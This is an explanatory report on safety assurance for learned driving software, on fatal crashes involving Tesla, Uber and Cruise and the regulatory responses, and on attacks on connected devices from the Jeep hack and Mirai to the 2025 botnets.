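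*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that AMLAS covers only offline supervised learning, in which people train the model on labelled examples before installing it and it does not learn on the road. This avoids Winfield's objection to products that keep learning. AMLAS bases its safety requirements on performance, such as the share of pedestrians the model detects, and robustness, meaning that small changes in the input do not change the result. Researchers have shown why robustness matters by sticking small images on traffic signs, which caused classifiers to misread them. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that techniques for guaranteeing robustness work only on fairly simple systems, not on a car's object detector. They also consider robustness the wrong goal on its own; a detector that misses every wheelchair in any light would still be robust in that respect.

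ISO brought much of this work together for cars in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). The document applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds and concentrates on machine learning. It has separate chapters on safety arguments, requirements, data, testing and safety analysis, and another on cars already on the road, including how a maker should retrain a model, validate it again and approve it for release. BSI, the British standards body, worked through one example, a learned object detector, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (January 2025), but left out some of the requirements.

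PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO marked this one for revision in February 2026 and abandoned proposals for two successors of the same type. In June 2026 ISO began a report on applying the document to particular automotive uses. On 7 October it registered two projects for full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any type of AI. Later parts will cover the details for machine learning and other methods. Both projects are at an early stage, so carmakers in 2026 still use the 2024 document.

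### A small safety case

An invented example shows how such an argument works. A company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed route through a university campus, in daylight and at up to 30 km/h. Its main claim is that the shuttle will stop before it hits any pedestrian who stands in its path and is visible from at least 20 metres away. The company supports this with four smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
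|---|---|
| The software detects the pedestrian at least 15 metres away | 3,000 recorded encounters on the route, with no misses |
| The shuttle starts to brake within half a second of detection | Timing measurements with the computer under its heaviest load |
| The brakes stop it from 30 km/h within 7 metres | Track tests on wet asphalt with worn tyres and a full load |
| It does not run in the dark or above 30 km/h | Tests of the light sensor and the speed limiter |

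At 30 km/h the shuttle travels 4.2 metres in half a second and needs another 7 metres to brake. It therefore stops in a little over 11 metres, with nearly 4 metres to spare. If all four smaller claims are true, the main claim follows.

The evidence that the software detects pedestrians reliably is weaker than it looks. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 3,000 encounters without a miss give 95% confidence only that the software misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. If ten pedestrians a day step into the shuttle's path, the software could still miss one about every hundred days. The company could reduce the speed, collect much more evidence, or add a second way to detect people.

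Then a critic asks how the engineers found the 3,000 encounters. They had searched months of recordings for moments when the software reported a pedestrian. The test therefore left out every pedestrian the software missed, so the software could not have failed it. This doubt defeats the first claim, and with it the main one, even though every number in the test report is correct. The braking tests and timing measurements are still valid. To repair the case, people would have to watch randomly chosen recordings and mark the pedestrians themselves, without seeing what the software had reported.

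Such a mistake is easy to make because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, training requires so much data that developers often have another AI system label it. They want a strong case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no new fact would overturn it, and they want critics to attack it before anyone relies on it. Those critics need access to the raw recordings as well as the company's summary, because nobody outside the company could have found this fault without the recordings.

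### Rules for keeping a safe distance

Another approach is to prove mathematically that a car's driving decisions are safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed such a method, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology that Intel bought that year. They wanted minimum requirements that every self-driving car would have to satisfy and that outsiders could check, at a cost low enough for millions of cars.

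One requirement is the distance a car must keep from the vehicle ahead. RSS assumes a bad case. The front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, fairly gently. The minimum safe distance *d* is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* is the front vehicle's speed, *t* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b* is the weakest braking it will apply, and *B* is the hardest braking the front vehicle can manage. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front vehicle's. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

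Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car responds in half a second, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and will brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the front vehicle can brake at up to 8 m/s². Then *d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is roughly the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend. If the rear car is certain to brake at 6 m/s² or more, the distance falls to 22 metres. Somebody has to choose these values, trading safety against the flow of traffic. If the values are very cautious, human drivers will keep cutting into the gap.

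When the gap becomes too small, the car must brake. Other rules cover lane changes, right of way and similar matters. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) reports the proposal's claim that there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules. The paper notes that the rules were written as equations of motion and not in logic, so their consequences could not be derived formally. It develops a logic of obligations and permissions for that purpose. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) took the equations further, using a theorem-proving program to show that cars obeying the rule on following distance do not collide. It then converted the model into code in a way that ensures the proof still holds for the code. Engineers can run that code in a simulator to check whether simulated cars behave as the model predicts. The proof covers only movement along the lane.

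RSS can show that a decision is safe without millions of miles of driving, but it assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. In the example, if the software overestimates the front vehicle's speed by 3 metres per second, it calculates a safe distance of 32 metres, which is 8 metres too short. If it fails to detect the front vehicle, it applies no following rule. Russell and colleagues had accepted this limit for practical proofs. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites attempts to include uncertain perception, among them a variant called PURSS. Such a variant can widen the gap when the software reports high uncertainty, but it helps less when the software is wrong and reports high confidence.

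### Guards around a learned component

The remaining option, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, is a guard that checks each action of the learned software and overrules any that looks dangerous, so that the safety case can rest on the guard.

This design works best when the guard needs no AI. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect that it is about to leave and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, whatever the AI commands. Designers can sometimes change a product to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track so that it does not have to recognise cyclists.

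One possible guard for a car on a public street is an emergency brake like those already fitted to many cars, which reacts to any obstacle ahead. But forward collisions are only part of the danger. One US study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A guard that braked hard whenever it detected a possible obstacle would also be unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for the car behind.

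Bloomfield and Rushby consider a reply to part of this objection. A crash can begin in many ways, but in the last second a car can only brake or swerve, so a simple guard may not need to understand the cause. Engineers then have fewer responses to verify. The guard still has to detect the danger in time and choose the right response, and one with simple sensors will often detect it late.

A guard with learned perception could act earlier and more smoothly, but safety would again depend on learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise two proposed guards, the AI Safety Force Field and REDriver (which checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic law), because both rely on the main system's model of the surroundings. If that model omits a pedestrian, the guard approves the path as if the pedestrian were not there. A guard that applied the RSS rules to the same model would make the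 same mistake.

Engineers could give the guard its own sensors and its own trained model. If each system missed one pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. But some scenes are hard for any system, such as a person whom another car has just thrown into the road. If the guard also misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the main system misses, both will miss one in 100,000, a thousand times as many. Engineers cannot establish the true overlap by testing, because joint failures are so rare that it would again take an impractical number of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different systems in combination are generally more reliable than one, but they object to claiming a precise benefit that nobody can measure.

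Two systems can also disagree, and the car then needs a way to combine their results. Before a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car's software kept changing its classification of a woman walking a bicycle across the road, and it never worked out her path. Engineers now have better methods of combining sensor data, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no way to provide assurance for these methods.

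Their preferred arrangement resembles the protection of a nuclear power station. The ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes if conditions move outside a safe range, and a simple, thoroughly checked system shuts the plant down if both fail. In a car, a separate learned safety system would back up the learned driving system, and a conventional emergency brake would back up both. The middle system can be imperfect. If it handles most dangerous situations smoothly, the emergency brake will rarely act, and passengers may accept how harshly it stops the car. The strongest claim in the safety case still rests on the brake, which cannot prevent every kind of crash.

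They also suggest a different way to build the car's model of its surroundings. Most perception software starts with an image and works out which objects could have produced it. The car could instead use its existing model to predict what the sensors will record next, then compare the prediction with the actual readings. A large difference would be a sign that the model is wrong, perhaps because it lacks a pedestrian, and the car could slow down before identifying what was there.

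## Inattentive drivers, fatal crashes and the end of Cruise, 2016–2026

Most cars that steer themselves rely on a human driver to watch for the software's mistakes. The software in a Level 2 car may go for hours without a serious mistake, and the driver's attention drifts because the system seems to work. Researchers call this tendency automation complacency.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used a simple flight simulator to measure the effect. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They also had to notice and correct any faults the system missed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes, they caught about 82%. Volunteers with no other task caught nearly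 all of them, so the faults were not too hard to spot.

Better automation can therefore leave people no safer. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99 in 100, so one goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90 in 100, one still goes uncaught every 100,000 miles.

### Williston, Florida, 2016

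On 7 May 2016 a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, in the path of a Tesla Model S. The driver of the Tesla had switched on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. Neither he nor the car braked. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, tearing off its roof and killing him. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its investigators had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the data, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

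The car's records contain no sign that its software detected the truck. Tesla had designed the collision warning and emergency brake to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not traffic crossing the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency brakes, and none had designed one for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year.

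The driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and react. His last recorded action was to set the cruising speed, almost two minutes before the crash. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed it with a chime six times, but a brief touch of the wheel was enough to restart the sequence. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, although two devices were too damaged to examine conclusively.

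Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by measuring the force on the steering wheel, which is a poor guide to where he was looking. Tesla told owners in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps. This road had side roads joining it directly, but the software would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there.

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, because the systems had performed as designed. Eight months later the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed the car's design for letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods. The agencies largely agreed about how the car had behaved, but it remained unclear how far a maker must design for drivers who ignore the manual. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial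 Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the death of another driver on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, when his Tesla, with Autopilot engaged, hit a semitrailer.

### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

Uber's test cars had trained employees behind the wheel to supervise them. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows why the car did not brake in time.

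| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary; from 3.9 seconds, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
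| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary; from 2.5 seconds, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, but software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | Operator turns the wheel |

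The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber had designed the software to discard an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. After each change, the software treated the woman as a new object with no past movement, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber's operators told investigators they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

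The delay in braking was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so if a hazard required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to less than 20 mph, according to a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

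Uber had switched off the emergency brake that Volvo had fitted to the car, whose radar signals interfered with those of Uber's equipment. That left the operator as the only protection. In the half-hour or so that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up only one second before it.

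The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her less hard. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. In autumn 2017 Uber had gone from two people in each car to one person doing both jobs, which allowed it to run more test cars. Managers had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

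### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane. A Cruise car ran her over, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The car had missed several chances to avoid her, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which draws on two investigations that Cruise commissioned. As she walked across its lane, it accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. Almost five seconds before the car hit her, the software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a collision between them. After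 the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her. She re-entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and braking at that moment would have prevented the impact. The software ordered braking about half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle.

Three errors then led the car to drive on, according to Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. It recorded a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to that kind of collision by pulling over to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after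 stopping. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the car halted only because a wheel was slipping against them, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have gone as far as 100 feet.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco had criticised Cruise for stranded cars. But Koopman argues that after hitting something that might be a person, a car should wait for remote staff to look before it moves. Exponent accepted that a human driver would have known there had been a collision and got out to check.

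Cruise's chief executive called the crash extremely rare and cited the company's overall safety record as a reason to keep the fleet running. This was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, five million miles without such an injury shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one per 1.7 million miles, and it doesn't show what the car will do after a kind of collision it has never had.

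### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. Cruise (2024) published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to find out what those officials learned. Employees planned to show them a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed it. Reporters saw a version that left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct their accounts.

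NHTSA received the full video within hours, but Cruise's written reports to the agency, one and ten days after the crash, omitted the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging.

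Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them. The firm reached that finding without interviewing any regulators, and it could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Koopman notes that a senior Cruise lawyer and the communications director both approved a draft account for NHTSA that left out the dragging. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

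By then Cruise's chief executive had resigned, and the company had dismissed nine other executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024 GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service and moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars.

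### The Autopilot recall and Full Self-Driving

In December 2023 NHTSA moved closer to the view the NTSB had taken after Williston. Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, because the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part.

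In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Cars that had received it were still crashing, and owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could switch it off again. No warning keeps every driver attentive, so some crashes would be expected even if the update worked. To judge it, investigators need to compare crashes per mile before and after the update on similar roads, and most of that data is held only by Tesla.

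Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more capable system. It follows a route through city streets and makes turns and lane changes, but it is still Level 2. In October 2024 NHTSA began to investigate how it performs in fog, sun glare and airborne dust, after four crashes in such conditions, one of which killed a pedestrian. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and its software has to detect when they cannot see well and warn the driver. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA has evidence that the software can fail to do so, or warn too late, and that in some incidents FSD never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it. Amodei and colleagues had warned of this kind of misplaced confidence in 2016.

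In 2026 NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, a step it takes when a defect may be real and significant, and extended it to more than 3.2 million cars. Land Line reported in *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file are fully blacked out or contain Tesla's requests to keep material secret.

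A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations. NHTSA had 58 reports of cars with FSD engaged running red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road or breaking other rules. They included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua report reprinted in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. By December NHTSA was examining 62 complaints, and it later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. In its defence, Tesla says it repeatedly tells drivers that the car cannot drive itself. Many of the drivers involved said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. Even an attentive driver may have only a second or two to stop a car that sets off through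 a red light.

In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) described three more fatal US crashes, based on NHTSA's partly redacted records. Autopilot or FSD was engaged in each, but that does not show that it caused the crash. Tesla has meanwhile begun carrying passengers without a driver. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit of its certification the same day, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

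### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and he admitted he had been careless. Lawyers for the victims replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. They also hired an expert who recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find.

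In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal, citing errors of law and irregularities at the trial. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The verdict showed that a driver's admitted carelessness does not necessarily protect the carmaker, although other courts do not have to follow a jury's decision.

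### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says its systems make driving much safer. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology in use, compared with one for every 702,000 miles by American drivers in general. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so the figure includes crashes in which the system handed control to the driver just beforehand.

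But the two numbers come from different kinds of driving. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose everyone, with or without Autopilot, crashes once per four million miles on highways and once per million miles on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 30% of all miles are on highways, there will be one crash per 3.1 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.3 million miles nationally. Autopilot will look more than twice as safe, although it makes no difference on either kind of road.

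The two figures also cover different crashes. Tesla counts those severe enough to set off airbags or similar restraints, while the national figure includes many milder ones reported to the police. Teslas are newer than the average American car, and their owners differ from other drivers. For the same quarter, Tesla reported one crash per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without Autopilot. Using that figure for comparison removes some of these differences, but not the difference in roads.

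When NHTSA closed its Williston investigation in January 2017, it reported that Teslas had crashed almost 40% less often after Tesla installed automatic steering. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, sued for the data and published its analysis in 2019. Most of the 43,781 cars were missing some mileage, which made the crash rate before installation look too high. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation. This removed the basis for NHTSA's claim, but it is not good evidence that automatic steering causes crashes, because the group was small and may not have been typical.

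Tesla's figures also measure the software and the driver together. If a driver grabs the wheel and prevents a crash, the miles still count in the system's favour. If the comparison is fair, the figures are reasonable evidence about a supervised product, but they cannot show how the software would perform without a driver supervising it.

### What the crashes changed

After the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the time a driver could keep their hands off the wheel. Under an update in September 2016, a driver who ignored three warnings also lost automatic steering for an hour or until they restarted the car. Between 8 and 45 mph, the first alert could still take ten minutes to appear. The NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of sensing attention. In February 2020, it said Tesla was the only one that had not replied.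 In 2021, Tesla began monitoring drivers with a camera inside the car.

After the Tempe crash, Uber stopped discarding tracking history, accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency brake on. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This is weak evidence of general safety, because the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent.

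The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require companies that test developmental systems to submit safety self-assessments, which had been voluntary (letter from NHTSA, 2020). NHTSA did not make the assessments compulsory, but in June 2021 it ordered companies to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems and automated driving systems. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

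Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would remain stationary after a crash like the one in San Francisco. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports and to give the agency more detailed information about its operations.

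## Connected devices and the attacks on them, 2015–2026

Investigators can usually reconstruct a car crash, but a hijacked household camera generally keeps working, so its owner notices nothing and nobody investigates. Most evidence about connected devices therefore comes from researchers who break into them and from the traffic that hijacked devices send to other people's computers.

### The Jeep recall

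In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, remotely took control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee while it was on the road. They got in through Uconnect, the car's internet-connected entertainment system, and could do anything from taking over the dashboard screen to shutting off the engine, according to SecurityWeek. Some Uconnect systems accepted connections from other devices on the Sprint mobile network, so an attacker did not have to be near the car. CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, points to experiments from 2011, four years earlier, in which researchers had gained remote control of a car's physical functions.

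Fiat Chrysler (FCA) issued a patch that owners could download to a USB stick and plug into the car, according to CIO's *Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles after Jeep hack*. In the same week it recalled 1.4 million vehicles and added protection on the network side, which required nothing from owners or dealers. If 70% of owners had installed the patch, 420,000 of the recalled vehicles would still have had the flaw. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked and whether other FCA vehicles had similar units. In August, FCA added 7,810 Jeep Renegades to the recall.

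FCA recalled cars for a security flaw that had not yet hurt anyone. The company said that no criminal had ever hacked one of its vehicles remotely, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. But in *Important Safety Recall*, a notice to Jeep owners, it acknowledged that an intrusion could distract the driver and cause a crash without warning.

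### Why cheap devices stay insecure

FCA could write to the owners of its cars and offer them a free repair at a dealer, as US law required. The maker of a $30 camera may not know who bought it and may no longer employ engineers who understand its software.

Many makers gave every unit of a model the same factory password, a practice British law has banned since 2024. Few buyers changed it, so anyone who learned the password for one camera could get into thousands. Updates are also hard to provide, because the device must be able to check that an update is genuine and restore the old version if the new one fails, and both take memory and engineering that add to the price. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) note that a few security-conscious companies control the most sensitive software on phones and computers, whereas household devices come from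 many makers, each with its own mixture of programs.

Makers also tend to stop supporting devices before customers stop using them. Loke (2019) points out in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* that some connected devices are built into buildings or street lights and may stay there for decades. In October 2025 Google stopped supporting its first two generations of Nest thermostat, the first of which went on sale in 2011. They still control the heating, but owners can no longer adjust them by phone, and Google no longer fixes their software. If a maker sells the same number of cameras every year and supports each for five years, but customers keep them for twelve, then eventually seven in every twelve cameras in use will have no support. Antonakakis and colleagues warned that such products would split into a protected group and an unprotected one, as had happened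 with computers still running Windows XP.

The owner of a hijacked camera has little reason to act, because the camera still works and the damage is done to someone else. Even a person who discovers the hijacking cannot easily warn the owner, since nothing public identifies who owns a device on the internet. Antonakakis and colleagues suggested that makers might at least require buyers to register an email address.

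### Mirai

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, was malicious software that turned household devices into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, Mirai's creators used it against rival companies that hosted the game Minecraft, then tried to sell the victims protection. The botnet carried out denial-of-service attacks, which send a website or network so much traffic that real users cannot get through.

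Each infected device contacted internet addresses at random and, when it found a device that allowed remote logins, tried factory passwords from a short list. If one worked, the operator's servers installed Mirai on that device. The operator didn't need to discover anything new about the devices' software. Mirai spread to 834 devices in its first minute, 11,000 in ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in 20 hours. At first the number doubled about every 75 minutes, which was slow compared with earlier worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). Blaster, which attacked Windows computers in 2003, doubled every nine minutes.

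Antonakakis and colleagues measured Mirai's spread with a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses whose incoming traffic they monitored. Infected devices tried addresses at random, so about one in 840 attempts reached the telescope, and each attempt carried a mark that identified it as Mirai's. They counted how many devices were scanning for new targets at the start of each hour. The botnet had 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, peaked at 600,000 in late November, and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

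A botnet of 600,000 devices can send its target 600 gigabits a second if each device sends one megabit a second, less than a typical video stream. On 21 September 2016, Mirai sent 623 gigabits a second to the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime. The botnet had not yet reached its peak size, so if every device took part, each sent an average of two or three megabits a second.

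A month later an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The same botnet was attacking game servers that day, and Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker targeted Dyn because it served the PlayStation network. The disruption to the four companies was probably incidental. About 71% of the addresses in a sample from the attack matched known Mirai devices, so other machines may also have taken part.

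Most of the devices' owners lived far from the victims. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. A US safety rule could not have applied to most of the infected devices.

Mirai's later history also shows that companies with technical control over many connections could fix devices that hundreds of thousands of individual owners had not repaired. One of Mirai's creators had published the code in September, and other attackers built their own versions. In November one version exploited a flaw in the remote-management software of home routers, pushed the botnet to its peak and cut off customers of Deutsche Telekom. The company could update its routers automatically, so it repaired them quickly. Elsewhere, infections on three large networks in Colombia, Vietnam and Brazil fell by at least 80% over five months, which Antonakakis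 and colleagues take as a sign that the network operators had stepped in.

### A worm that could spread between lamps

A device can be open to attack even without a direct internet connection. For *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2017), Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues built a worm that spread from one Philips Hue smart lamp to its neighbours over the short-range radio through which the lamps receive commands. Monitoring the home's internet connection would therefore not have detected it. Loke reports that in one demonstration, team members flew a drone to within 100 metres of a building, infected the lamps inside and made them flash "SOS". Philips fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

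A worm that spreads by radio from lamp to lamp can cross a city only if there are enough lamps. Mathematicians have found that, for points scattered at random, a chain of contacts can extend across a large area only if each point has on average at least about 4.5 others within reach. If an infected lamp can reach others within 100 metres, it covers 0.031 square kilometres, so the threshold is about 143 lamps per square kilometre. For Paris, which covers about 105 square kilometres, that means about 15,000 lamps, the same figure that Ronen and colleagues estimated. With fewer lamps, an outbreak would die out near where it began. The true threshold could be quite different, because real lamps cluster in particular buildings and walls weaken radio signals. Still, the calculation shows that the same product may be fairly harmless in a town where a few hundred people own it and dangerous after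 it becomes popular, which a test of one lamp cannot reveal.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Nine years after Mirai, the largest attacks were about 50 times as big. In November 2025 the Aisuru botnet and its offshoot Kimwolf sent 31.4 terabits (31,400 gigabits) of traffic a second for 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News (2026). Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* gives the date as 19 December. November seems more likely because The Hacker News lists the December attacks separately, with a peak of 24 terabits a second, and Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) also gives November.

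Aisuru had taken over familiar products, including home routers, video recorders, cameras and firewalls, according to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet*. Kimwolf added more than two million Android devices, including internet-connected televisions. Faster home connections explain much of the growth in attacks. An attack of 15.72 terabits a second that Microsoft attributed to Aisuru came from 500,000 addresses, according to Techzine. That is about 31 megabits a second from each address, at least ten times what a Mirai device sent to Krebs's website.

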